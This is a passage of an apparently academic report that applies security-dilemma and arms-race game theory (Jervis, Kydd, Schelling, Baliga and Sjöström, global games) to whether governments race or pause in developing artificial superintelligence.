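Past behaviour is a safer guide but a poor one. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that if behaviour alone gave the answer, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. He looks instead to the archives. If fear drove the Cold War, private records should show that leaders saw their own conduct as protecting the status quo and would have welcomed measures to stabilise it. The main obstacle to a settlement should have been each side's fear that the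 other would exploit it. Evidence for the deterrence model would look more like the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov's private remark to an American reporter in 1946 that Western concessions would only bring further demands.

Even good records can leave it unclear whether a move was defensive or aggressive. The Cuban missile crisis at first looked like a product of mutual fear. Later research suggested that Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But Jervis thinks he wanted that pressure mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes it look defensive again. The classification depends on whether one looks at his immediate aim or at the reasons behind it. A government that seeks AI supremacy because it thinks nothing less will keep it safe is hard to classify for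 the same reason.

Even in hindsight, we may not be able to tell who judged a rival best, because one case cannot show whether a probability estimate was wrong. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that a leader who called a rival "probably" aggressive was not necessarily mistaken if the rival turned out to be peaceful.

### Offence, defence and four situations

The strength of the spiral depends partly on technology. Jervis's 1978 article identifies two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. The second is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. Together, these variables give four situations.

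| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma remains, but states can find policies that keep both safe |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

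When offence has the advantage, T rises and S falls, so restraint requires more trust. When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, their beliefs about each other change rather than these payoffs. Peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor reveals its intentions before it is ready, and governments can agree to ban the weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, mostly because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They expected a short war that would favour whoever struck first, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If leaders had understood this, he argues, the first decade of the twentieth century would have been the doubly stable case. Governments' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter more than its actual capabilities.

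States can sometimes create a defensive advantage by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could not defeat the American fleet far from Japanese waters, and the Americans would have found it hard to attack Japan without fortified bases.

### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could favour either offence or defence. If the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) would defeat every rival, as advocates of racing often assume, offence has an extreme advantage. Software is also easy to copy, so whoever leads in capability could quickly deploy many attackers.

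A system that finds flaws in software can also help repair them, and defenders can examine their own code before anyone attacks it. If capabilities grow gradually, a state that is behind has time to respond. Jervis treats mutual nuclear deterrence as the equivalent of a defensive advantage, because an attacker would face destruction in return. As long as missile submarines can hide and fire back, an AI lead does not make conquest safe. Experts have not settled whether that will last. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

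Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same model, running on the same chips, can write business software, help design drugs and search for weaknesses in a power grid. Jervis observes that railways and roads alarm a neighbour most when they have no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain them. A data centre nearly always has commercial value, so building one reveals little about a government's aims, and an ambitious state can prepare openly.

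Some AI work is mainly protective, such as repairing software or defending hospitals and power stations. Jervis quotes Sir John Simon, a British Foreign Secretary of the 1930s, who said that practical people could place many cases clearly on one side even without a precise line between offensive and defensive arms. Perry World House's contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. But that distinction would not solve the problem by itself, because a civilian laboratory could build the system that a rival fears most. Protective work can also help a state that means to win, since better defences against theft preserve a leader's advantage.

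Frontier model development therefore belongs in the top row of the table, where offence and defence look alike. Governments that expect a sudden and decisive lead will act as if they were in the doubly dangerous situation. Those that expect gradual gains and a working nuclear deterrent can hold back with less risk to themselves.

### A spiral without mistakes

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) turns Jervis's verbal account of the spiral into a mathematical model. Each state is either a security seeker, which prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival (R > T in the payoffs used here), or a greedy state, which prefers exploitation (T > R). Each government knows its own motives but not its rival's, and it revises its estimate of the rival's motives when it sees what the rival builds.

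Greedy states are more likely to build, but some security seekers build too because they are afraid. A rational observer should therefore treat building as evidence of greed, though not as proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the observer how far to move. Let g be the initial probability that the rival is greedy, a the probability that a greedy state races, and b the probability that a security seeker races. After seeing the rival race, the observer should estimate the probability that it is greedy as

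ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

Suppose that 20 of 100 possible rivals are greedy and the other 80 are security seekers. If 90 per cent of the greedy rivals race, and 50 per cent of the security seekers race out of fear, then 18 greedy rivals and 40 security seekers race. Seeing a rival race therefore raises the estimated chance that it is greedy from 20 per cent to 18 in 58, or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose the observer wrongly assumes that only 10 per cent of security seekers race, perhaps because it cannot imagine that anyone fears it. It expects 8 of the 80 to race, so it thinks 18 of the 26 racers are greedy. The same evidence now raises its estimate that a racer is greedy to 69 per cent.

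| Estimated chance that the rival is greedy | Observer who allows for fear | Observer who underestimates fear |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing anything | 20% | 20% |
| After the rival races | 31% | 69% |
| After the rival restrains | 5% | 3% |
| Average over all 100 rivals | 20% | 41% |

The last row shows why Jervis's explanation needs misperception and Kydd's does not. Jervis explains how states come to exaggerate each other's hostility. Rational observers become more suspicious of rivals that race and less suspicious of those that do not, but their average estimate does not change. For them to become too suspicious on average, something must distort how they read the evidence, such as the failures of empathy that Jervis describes. Kydd explains why a build-up causes fear at all, which needs only that greedy states build up more often than security seekers do. A rational rival will then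 become more afraid of any state that races, even a peaceful one.

The contrast is less sharp in Jervis's later work. In 1978 he wrote that the dilemma operates "much more strongly" when leaders do not understand it, which implies that it still operates to some extent when they do. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes tragic spirals from two kinds of blunder. In a tragic spiral, each state knows that its measures threaten the other but sees no other way to be safe. In a blunder, states either overestimate how readily others give in to threats or misunderstand what others need to protect. He gives the American advance towards the Yalu river in 1950 as an example of misunderstanding, because Washington did not realise that China considered it vital to keep American forces away. Better knowledge of the rival can prevent a blunder, but it can end a tragic spiral only if it also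 shows the states a safer way to protect themselves.

In this example, understanding a rival's fear does not always make restraint easier. An observer who allows for fear at first puts the probability that the rival will restrain at only 42 per cent, because half of all security seekers race. An observer who underestimates fear puts it at 74 per cent. If the trust threshold is 50 per cent, the first observer races from the start, while the second begins by restraining. If the rival then races and both observers expect its habits to continue, the second lowers its estimate to 35 per cent and, feeling betrayed, switches to racing. The first lowers its estimate only to 38 per cent.

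A further round of building reveals less about a rival's motives the more frightened the rival already is. If security seekers raced half the time regardless of what the other state did, a second race would raise the careful observer's estimate that the rival is greedy from 31 to 45 per cent, and a third would raise it to 59. But a security seeker is more likely to race once its rival has started. If that probability rises to 90 per cent, the same as for a greedy state, further racing provides no evidence about motives and the estimate stays at 31 per cent. Both states may then keep racing even though each thinks the other is probably a security seeker, because each still expects the other to race.

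Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially costly, are the most likely to signal good intentions by not building arms. He examines such signals more closely in his later theory of reassurance.

### Race rhetoric and committed rivals

Governments also judge each other by what they say. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of talking about AI as a race as well as those of an actual race. These include pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

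In the Bayesian example, race rhetoric can do harm by raising a government's initial estimate of how likely its rival is to be greedy. If that estimate is 40 per cent instead of 20, the same evidence of racing raises it to 55 per cent instead of 31. Race rhetoric can also persuade people that the rival has no reason to be afraid, so that they read any build-up as ambition. The rival, in turn, may become more suspicious when it hears a country say that it must win, because a greedy state might say the same.

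Much of this talk comes from companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large American technology firms promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It cites an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Companies that want less regulation have a reason to say such things whatever the American government intends, so their statements are weak evidence of its aims. Officials in Beijing may still find them hard to ignore, especially when American politicians repeat them.

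But the rhetoric may also be accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that it reflects real changes in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals to lead the world in AI. If a rival is determined to win, softer language will not stop it, and a government that attributes a rival's every move to fear may repeat Britain's mistake with Hitler. Even a 31 per cent chance that the rival is greedy may be enough to rule out restraint when restraining alone would be catastrophic.

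A committed racer, a state that races regardless of what it expects its rival to do, is not necessarily greedy. Jervis's 2001 article describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion if they could be safe, but they cannot both be safe. If each feels secure only with the larger army, promises of good behaviour will not satisfy either. The same is true of two governments that each feel secure only while they lead in AI.

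A government that thinks losing control of AI is unlikely may also race without wanting to dominate. Observers can easily mistake this for greed because, as Jervis noted in 1988, leaders surprised by another state's unwelcome behaviour usually think they misread its motives rather than its situation. Convincing evidence of the danger might address such a government's reason for racing, but threats and reassurance would not.

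## How a small chance of a committed racer can push everyone to race

Even if committed racers are rare, a peaceful government cannot rule out that its rival is one. It also knows that its rival has the same doubt about it, and that this doubt alone may lead the rival to race. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such doubts can reinforce each other until two rational players attack even though neither wanted to.

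### The burglar

Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder may expect the burglar to think this, and shoot before he does. Two business partners who could each run off with the firm's money are in the same position.

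Schelling first tried to write the problem as a series of probabilities: that the other man wants to attack, that he thinks I want to attack, that he thinks I think he wants to attack, and so on. He gave this up because the earlier probabilities don't determine the later ones. He then gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when he should not, because he is irrational, secretly prefers to attack or makes a mistake. Both players know both chances. A player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if only he attacks, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if only the other attacks. The trust threshold is therefore one half.

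Fear does not build up in this game. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, each can still be 80 per cent confident that the other won't attack, so neither chooses to. If one player has an 80 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first foresees this and attacks too. The known chance of a mistake either justifies an attack by itself or has no effect on what the players choose.

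Schelling found other settings in which fear does grow step by step. In one, both men are nervous, and each becomes more likely to shoot as the other does. In another, states rely on warning systems that make mistakes. A state that fears a surprise attack will respond to weaker evidence of one, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival reason to do the same. In the third, a government decides by vote. If its members need different amounts of fear before they favour attack, a majority for attack becomes more likely as they see more danger. This third setting is probably the closest to AI policy, which ministries, legislatures and companies all help to decide.

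### A game with hidden costs

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how the same fear can build up between two rational players with no internal divisions. Each decides whether to build a new weapon, which corresponds to racing, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −c | m − c |
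| Player does not build | −d | 0 |

Here m is the gain from being the only player with the weapon, d is the loss from being the only one without it, and c is the cost of building it. Both players know m and d, but each knows only its own c, which is called its type. Baliga and Sjöström draw the two costs independently from one distribution, which both players know, and assume that d is higher than any possible cost.

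A player whose cost lies between m and d has the payoffs of a stag hunt. A player whose cost is below m is a committed racer, because it builds regardless of what it expects the rival to do.

Let r be the probability that the rival builds. Building is then worth (1 − r)m − c, because the player pays the cost in any case and gains m only if the rival holds back. Not building is worth −rd. Building is at least as good when

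c ≤ m + (d − m)r.

A player will accept a higher cost of building when its rival is more likely to build. Each type therefore has its own trust threshold, p* = (d − c)/(d − m), which is low for a player with a high cost of building and close to 1 for a player that is almost committed.

### The contagion

If d = 10 and m = 0.2, falling behind is fifty times as bad as getting ahead is good. If costs are also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9, the chance that a player is a committed builder, with a cost below 0.2, is 2.2 per cent.

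A player who expects only committed builders to build should build if its own cost is at most 0.2 + 9.8 × 0.022, or about 0.42. That raises the share of types that build to 4.6 per cent. A player who reasons one step further sees a 4.6 per cent chance that its rival will build, and should build if its cost is at most 0.65, which raises the share to 7.3 per cent. The next two rounds of reasoning raise it to 10.1 and then 13.3 per cent. The share passes one half in the twelfth round and reaches 100 per cent in the eighteenth.

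These percentages describe what a player should expect of its rival. The chance that neither of the two players is a committed builder is almost 96 per cent, but both build anyway. If each government has a cost of 5, each ends up with −5 when both could have had 0.

Even governments with a low trust threshold end up building. A government with a cost of 9 needs to see only a 10 per cent chance that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If two such governments knew each other's costs, restraint would be both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. But when costs are hidden, each concludes that the other will certainly build, so even the 10 per cent threshold is not met.

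Jervis thought that the spiral depends partly on leaders who do not understand it, but the players in this game build because they understand it fully. The result also goes further than Kydd's model, which has only two kinds of state. Baliga and Sjöström point out that his security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Suppose that every uncommitted player in the present game had a cost of 5. Such a player would build only if it saw at least a 49 per cent chance that its rival would, so a 2.2 per cent chance of meeting a committed builder would not be enough to make it build. The contagion needs a continuous range of types, so that in every round some players become just fearful enough to build.

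### The multiplier condition

Whether the contagion reaches everyone depends on how the costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the probability that a player's cost is c or less, and let c̄ be the highest possible cost. The multiplier condition is

F(c)d ≥ c for every c from 0 to c̄.

The chance that a player's cost is c or less must be at least c/d for every possible cost c. With d = 10, at least 10 per cent of types must have costs of 1 or less, at least 50 per cent must have costs of 5 or less, and so on. When costs are uniform from 0 to 9, these figures are 11 and 56 per cent, so the condition holds.

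The condition compares a player's cost of building, c, with its expected loss from holding back. If the player expects every type with a lower cost to build, that loss is F(c)d. If F(c)d is at least c, the small extra chance of gaining m makes building strictly better. When this is true of every type, the contagion cannot stop at any of them. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone builds in the only equilibrium, however small m is, as long as it is above zero.

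If the condition fails and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types hold back. This happens when low costs are rare. Suppose F(c) = (c/9)², so that only a quarter of types have costs below 4.5, instead of half. Committed builders are then 0.05 per cent of types, and the contagion stops almost immediately, with the share of builders still at about 0.05 per cent.

But universal building remains an equilibrium, because every player would build if it were certain that its rival would. If players came to expect building with a probability above about 80 per cent, the same reasoning would raise that expectation to certainty. So the game is something like an ordinary stag hunt when the condition fails. When it holds, the structure of the game determines what the players expect, and a government cannot avoid the race by being optimistic.

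### Types that never build

The 2004 paper excludes any player that would hold back even if its rival were certain to build. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) drops this restriction. If costs are uniform from 0 to 12 and d is still 10, one type in six has a cost above 10 and never builds. Committed builders now make up 1.7 per cent of types. Fear raises the share that builds to 3.0 per cent, then 4.1 per cent, and eventually the share levels off at 9.1 per cent. At that level, only types with costs up to about 1.09 build.

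The contagion fades because each round adds fewer types than the one before. When costs run from 0 to 12, each additional percentage point of builders adds only 0.82 points in the next round, compared with 1.09 when costs run from 0 to 9. With uniformly distributed costs, the highest cost at which a player builds is mc̄ / (c̄ − (d − m)) whenever c̄ is above d, which gives the last three rows of the table.

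| Costs uniform from 0 to | Committed builders | Types that never build | Types that build in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2% | None | 100% |
| 10.5 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 28.6% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% |

A fairly small chance that the rival would never build is enough to prevent the worst outcome. This is partly because restraint spreads in the same way as fear, as Baliga (2023) notes in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*. With costs from 0 to 12, a player knows there is at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, so it should also hold back if its cost is above 8.4. That raises the share of types that hold back to 30 per cent, and the next round raises it to 41 per cent. The spread of restraint meets the spread of fear at the only equilibrium, where 9.1 per cent of types build.

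### Who might be the committed racer in AI

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the cost c can stand for anything private that makes a player more or less willing to build, not only money. Their 2004 paper mentions the prestige of leading a nuclear state, the wish to please an important constituency, and how much a leader cares about other goals. Similarly, a leader might want the glory of building the first ASI, or depend on the support of AI companies. A government might feel safe only while it leads, or believe that its own safety work is much better than its rival's.

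Schelling's chance of an attack by mistake also has a counterpart in AI racing. A government that intends to hold back may fail to control a company or military laboratory that carries on in secret. To a rival, that government looks much like a committed racer.

The most important private information may be a government's estimate of how likely an ASI is to escape control. In the small model used earlier, where losing is as bad as winning is good and catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, a government that puts this chance below 10 per cent races whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose each government forms its own estimate and thinks its rival's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 9 and 50 per cent. About 2.4 per cent of types are then committed racers. Fear of them leads only a few more types to race, and the share that races settles at about 3 per cent, although there is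 a second equilibrium in which every type races.

If the possible estimates run only from 9.8 to 15 per cent, committed racers are 3.8 per cent of types, hardly more than before. But fear now raises the share that races to 11 per cent, then 24, then 58, and then to everyone, because many types have estimates just above the 10 per cent limit and a little doubt about the rival is enough to make them race. Evidence that moved a government's estimate from 11 to 30 per cent would therefore change that government's own preferences and also give the rival less to fear, provided the rival knew of the evidence and expected it to have this effect.

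Committed racers may not be rare. In the survey data that Roussel and colleagues used, roughly half or more of the AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome below 10 per cent. These are researchers' views, not governments', and the 10 per cent threshold for counting as committed depends on the stakes assumed in the small model. But if governments' views were similar, a government would face about an even chance that its rival was committed. It would then hold back only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 18 per cent, even before allowing for rivals that race out of fear. Little contagion would then be needed to explain the race.

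Governments that would never race, whatever their rival did, are plausible mainly if a second racer adds to the danger. Neither the small model nor the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that it does. If it does, the mere possibility of such a government could stop the contagion.

### How much weight the result can bear

The contagion requires wide uncertainty about the size of the payoffs, even when everyone agrees on their order. The range of possible costs must extend down to those of committed builders without a gap. If governments are 97.8 per cent sure that their rival's cost is between 5 and 6, and see a 2.2 per cent chance that it is a committed builder, nobody else has to build. Rival powers study each other closely, and their remaining uncertainty might look more like this than like a uniform distribution from 0 to 9.

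It also requires uncertainty about both sides. Suppose one government's cost became public while the other's stayed hidden. With d = 10, m = 0.2 and costs uniform from 0 to 9, the known government and every uncommitted type of its rival could hold back as long as the known cost was at least 0.42, which would be true in about 95 per cent of cases. Both governments building would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Baliga and Sjöström also find that when committed builders are rare enough, even non-binding talk can prevent most of these races.

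The argument also requires players to reason through many steps. A player with a cost of 5 has a reason to build only once it expects at least 49 per cent of types to build, which takes twelve rounds of reasoning about reasoning after the committed builders. If it thinks its rival stops after two rounds, it puts the chance that the rival will build at 7.3 per cent and holds back. The rarer committed builders are, the more rounds the argument takes. If m is 0.01 instead of 0.2, only one type in 900 is committed, and the theory still predicts that everyone builds, but only after 44 rounds. The claim that an arbitrarily small chance of a committed racer can start a race is therefore least believable when the chance is very small. A chance of several per cent, with many governments close to the limit, requires far less reasoning from the players.

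The direction of the effect depends on d being larger than m. If the gain from getting ahead exceeds the loss from falling behind, a player is less inclined to build when its rival is likely to build, and the remaining uncommitted types have the payoffs of a game of chicken. Baliga shows that the most cautious types then back down for fear of meeting a committed builder, which encourages the bolder ones to build. An AI race could work this way if joining a rival's race were more dangerous than losing it.

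Some historical arms races resemble the model, but they cannot be used to test it. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the arms race between India and Pakistan. In 1999 an American research centre reported that Indians often said Pakistan understood that India had no hostile intentions, while many Pakistanis feared for their country's survival. Mutual fear of this kind fits the contagion, but it would also appear in a plain stag hunt that had settled on its worse equilibrium, and nobody can observe the hidden costs needed to distinguish the two.

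The assumption that the two costs are independent may fit AI least well. Prestige and domestic politics differ from country to country, but the danger of losing control of an ASI is largely the same for everyone. A government that finds new evidence of that danger has reason to think its rival has seen something similar, so it can infer something about the rival's type from its own.

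## Private estimates, noise and the point at which states switch to racing

When two governments study the same danger, such as losing control of an ASI, each knows that the other's estimate is probably close to its own. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analysed such situations in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later extended the work. In their models, called global games, each player in a coordination game receives only a private, slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. An ordinary stag hunt has two stable outcomes, but these small errors can leave only one.

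### Elimination from both ends

In the small model used earlier, with |D| = 9W and L = −W, a mutual pause, in which neither government builds ASI, is an equilibrium whenever the chance of catastrophe, q, is above 10 per cent. Now suppose that neither government knows q. Each acts on its own estimate, which may be up to 1 percentage point too high or too low, with all errors in that range equally likely. Neither has any other information about q. The figures below are calculated from this model, not measured from the behaviour of real governments.

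A government whose estimate is below 10 per cent races whatever it expects of its rival. A government whose estimate is 10.5 per cent would like to pause if its rival did, but the rival's estimate could be as low as 8.5 per cent, and there is a 28 per cent chance that it is below 10. The government can therefore be at most 72 per cent confident that the rival will pause. This is less than the 95 per cent trust threshold for an estimate of 10.5 per cent, so it races.

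The same reasoning rules out pausing at every estimate up to 11.1 per cent. A government whose estimate is slightly higher must now allow for rivals that race at estimates up to 11.1 per cent, so it races too. The second round raises this limit to 11.9 per cent, the third to 12.5 and the tenth to 15.2. The limit keeps rising towards 18.2 per cent but never passes it.

Elimination can also work down from high estimates of risk. Suppose that, above some very high level of risk, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government whose estimate is just below that level knows that its rival's may well be above it, so it pauses. Governments with slightly lower estimates can then count on more rivals to pause, so they pause too, and this continues down to the same point. The only rule left is to race if the estimate is below about 18 per cent and pause if it is above.

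### Even odds at the switching point

Elimination stops there because a government whose estimate falls exactly on the switching point sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will pause. The rival will race if its own estimate is lower and pause if it is higher. Both estimates come from the same true risk with the same kind of error, so each is equally likely to be the higher one.

At the switching point a government must also be indifferent between racing and pausing, so its trust threshold, p*, must equal one half. In this model p* = (1 − q)/(9q), which equals one half when q is 2/11, or 18.2 per cent. Comparing p* with one half is also the test for risk dominance. Carlsson and van Damme showed that players coordinate on the risk-dominant outcome as the errors in their estimates shrink towards zero.

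Even if better intelligence about the danger reduces the errors to at most a tenth of a percentage point, a government at the switching point still thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below that point. Smaller errors only shorten each step of the reasoning, so that the first reaches 10.2 per cent instead of 11.1. The result then requires the players to reason through a great many steps, as the contagion from committed racers does.

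Suppose the true risk is 15 per cent and both governments estimate it correctly. Each prefers a mutual pause and is certain that its rival does too, because the rival's estimate must lie between 13 and 17 per cent. Both race anyway, and each ends up with −1.35W instead of 0. They race because of their higher-order beliefs, or beliefs about what the other side believes. A rival with an estimate of 13 per cent would have to allow for an opponent at 11, and that opponent would have to allow for a rival at 9, which would race regardless.

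The more governments fear losing, the higher the risk at which they switch to racing. They switch at 25 per cent if L = −3W, but at about 14 per cent if losing does them no harm (L = 0). A promise to share the benefits of ASI with a state that held back could therefore prevent a race that neither side wanted.

### If restraint is never the dominant choice

The downward elimination assumes that restraint is dominant at some level of risk, but the small model has no such level. Racing is the better reply to racing at every risk below 100 per cent, because the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. Governments with estimates below 18.2 per cent still race, but those with higher estimates might pause, or they might all race, however high their estimates, because each expects the others to.

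A very small change supplies the missing assumption. If racing reduces each racer's payoff by 1 per cent of W, restraint is dominant when q is above 99 per cent, and the downward elimination then ends at 18.0 per cent. But the two estimates can differ by at most 2 points, so the elimination takes at least forty rounds. A government with an estimate of 30 per cent would be relying on a long chain of beliefs about beliefs that ends with someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain, and few officials are likely to find that reassuring.

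Restraint can also become the dominant strategy because a second racer adds to the danger. If each of two finished systems has an independent chance q of escaping control, restraint is dominant when q is above 11.1 per cent, and governments switch from racing to pausing at about 10.5 per cent. Whether a second project makes catastrophe more likely may therefore matter more than the size of the errors in either government's estimate.

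### When the estimate is public

Suppose both governments accept a public report that puts the risk between 14 and 16 per cent, and each knows the other accepts it, knows the other knows this, and so on. Neither government can then suspect that its rival's estimate is below 10 per cent, or that its rival suspects this of it. The upward elimination therefore cannot start, and the game again has two stable outcomes.

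Publishing an estimate makes the outcome depend on expectations again, and those can favour either racing or pausing. At 15 per cent risk this is an improvement, because private estimates would have led both governments to race. At 25 per cent it may make things worse. If restraint is dominant at very high risk, private estimates would have led both to pause, whereas after a public report they might race because each expects the other to.

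A public estimate can allow more than one equilibrium without being very accurate. Suppose errors follow a bell curve, private estimates have a standard error of 1 percentage point, and both governments also see a public estimate of 18 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 points. In one equilibrium, a government pauses whenever its combined estimate is above about 14 per cent, while in another it races at almost any estimate. The public estimate has this effect even though the private ones are more accurate, because each government knows exactly what public estimate the other has seen.

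### Separate and shared differences

Global games and the contagion from committed racers look like rival theories, since one needs estimates that are nearly identical and the other needs hidden costs that vary widely. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, treat them as two cases of one model. Each player has a private hostility, h, which is what it would gain by racing against a rival that holds back. The gain from racing rises by a fixed amount, f, if the rival is certain to race. A player therefore races when

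h + f × (probability that the rival races) > 0.

If f = 10, a player with h above 0 is a committed racer, and one with h below −10 never races. Players in between have stag hunt payoffs. The table gives the level of hostility above which a player races, for two examples. In the first, each player's h is drawn independently, with all values in the range equally likely. In the second, both players have almost the same h.

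| Range of possible hostility | Separate draws | Almost the same for both |
|---|---|---|
| −14 to 1 (few committed racers) | −2 | −5 |
| −11 to 4 (many committed racers) | −8 | −5 |

When each player's hostility is drawn separately, a player can judge its rival only from the distribution of possible rivals. A player with h = −4 holds back in the first example, where only 20 per cent of types race, and races in the second, where 80 per cent do. When hostility is almost the same on both sides, a player can infer its rival's hostility from its own. It then races if h is above −5, however common committed racers are across the range.

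Baliga and Sjöström derive a condition under which there is only one equilibrium. It holds when the players' hostility varies widely, either separately for each player or together, as in a global game. When hostility is drawn separately for each player, as in the table, its range has to be wider than f. The condition also explains the effect of a public report, which removes the uncertainty that both governments shared and leaves only separate differences too small to determine what either should expect.

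A real AI race probably mixes the two cases, since the danger is largely shared and domestic politics is not. Baliga and Sjöström also find that when differences are separate, the side with the better reputation can be the one that starts to race. If everyone knows that one side tends to be more hostile, the other side feels more threatened and races at levels of hostility at which its rival would hold back.

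None of this applies to chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of its rival. Small errors do not lead to a single equilibrium in that game. A single outcome requires either large private differences or a known difference in hostility, in which case the more hostile side gets its way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model territorial disputes in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* and find that a high cost of conflict produces chicken, while a low cost combined with a large first-mover advantage produces a stag hunt.

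### Predatory and preemptive motives

The switching point depends on two motives for racing, and a policy can weaken one while strengthening the other. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate them in a model of armed rivals who choose in each period between peace and a surprise attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, T − R in this report's notation, where R is the value of lasting peace. The preemptive motive is the gain from attacking a rival that is attacking anyway, P − S.

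If both sides know the payoffs exactly, peace is possible whenever R is at least as large as T, and the preemptive motive is irrelevant. If each sees the value of peace with a small private error, peace between equals survives only when

R − T > P − S.

Temptation alone decides whether peace is possible in the first case, while fear counts equally in the second.

Weapons affect the two motives differently. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that when both sides arm, every kind of war becomes worse for both. T falls, which always helps peace when the payoffs are known exactly. But S may fall faster than P, which gives each side more reason to strike before the other does. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

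| Weapons on both sides | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | Outcome with small private errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Peace possible |
| More | 10 | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | Attack |
| Enough for total destruction | 10 | −20 | −21 | −22 | 30 | 1 | Peace possible |

R is above T in every row, so peace would always be possible with exact information. With private errors, peace breaks down at moderate levels of armament but becomes possible again at extreme levels, because striking first saves very little once a war would ruin everyone. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons may have helped prevent the Cold War from turning into open war, while semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. They do not test this theoretical explanation against data.

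Stockpiles of AI chips could resemble the middle row. The more chips a rival has ready, the faster a state that pauses alone will fall behind, so S drops. T need not drop too, because extra chips do not necessarily make winning more dangerous. A build-up that each government sees as insurance could therefore raise the level of risk needed for both to agree to stop.

Unequal strength also has two opposing effects. It makes the stronger side more tempted to attack, so peace is harder when payoffs are known exactly. But the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by launching one, so both motives for preemption weaken. For unequal players, the test compares the product of the two sides' values of R − T with the product of their values of P − S.

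Suppose that two sides fight over a prize worth 10, which they divide in proportion to their weapons. Surprise doubles the attacker's effective weapons and halves the victim's, war costs each side 4, and lasting peace is worth 6.5 to each. With equal weapons, multiplying the two sides' values of R − T gives 6.25 and multiplying their values of P − S gives 9. Both attack because the second product is larger. If one side has ten times as many weapons as the other, the products are about 5.7 and 1.3, and peace is possible. Peace still requires the weaker side to be able to do enough damage, because if it could inflict only 3, the stronger side would gain by attacking.

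An American lead in AI could calm both governments in this way only if China kept some means of deterring the United States from using it. The comparison is also imperfect, because a state that is behind in AI may overtake a leader that pauses, whereas a weak army seldom gains much by surprising a much stronger one.

The same model gives a reason to protect a state that holds back alone. When both sides have exact information, promising to send peacekeepers who would arrive late weakens deterrence, because they would shorten the war for the attacker as well as the victim. When each side's information contains private errors, the promise can help, because it reduces what a peaceful side stands to lose. It helps most when the victim of a first strike would otherwise fall further behind as the war went on. Many people expect the loser of an AI race to fall further behind in the same way.

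### Knowing how far the rival has got

Besides being uncertain about danger and motives, the governments may not know how close each of them is to building ASI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) find in *Racing to the Precipice* that learning this can make a race more dangerous.

In their model every team races, and a team can show restraint only by taking more safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

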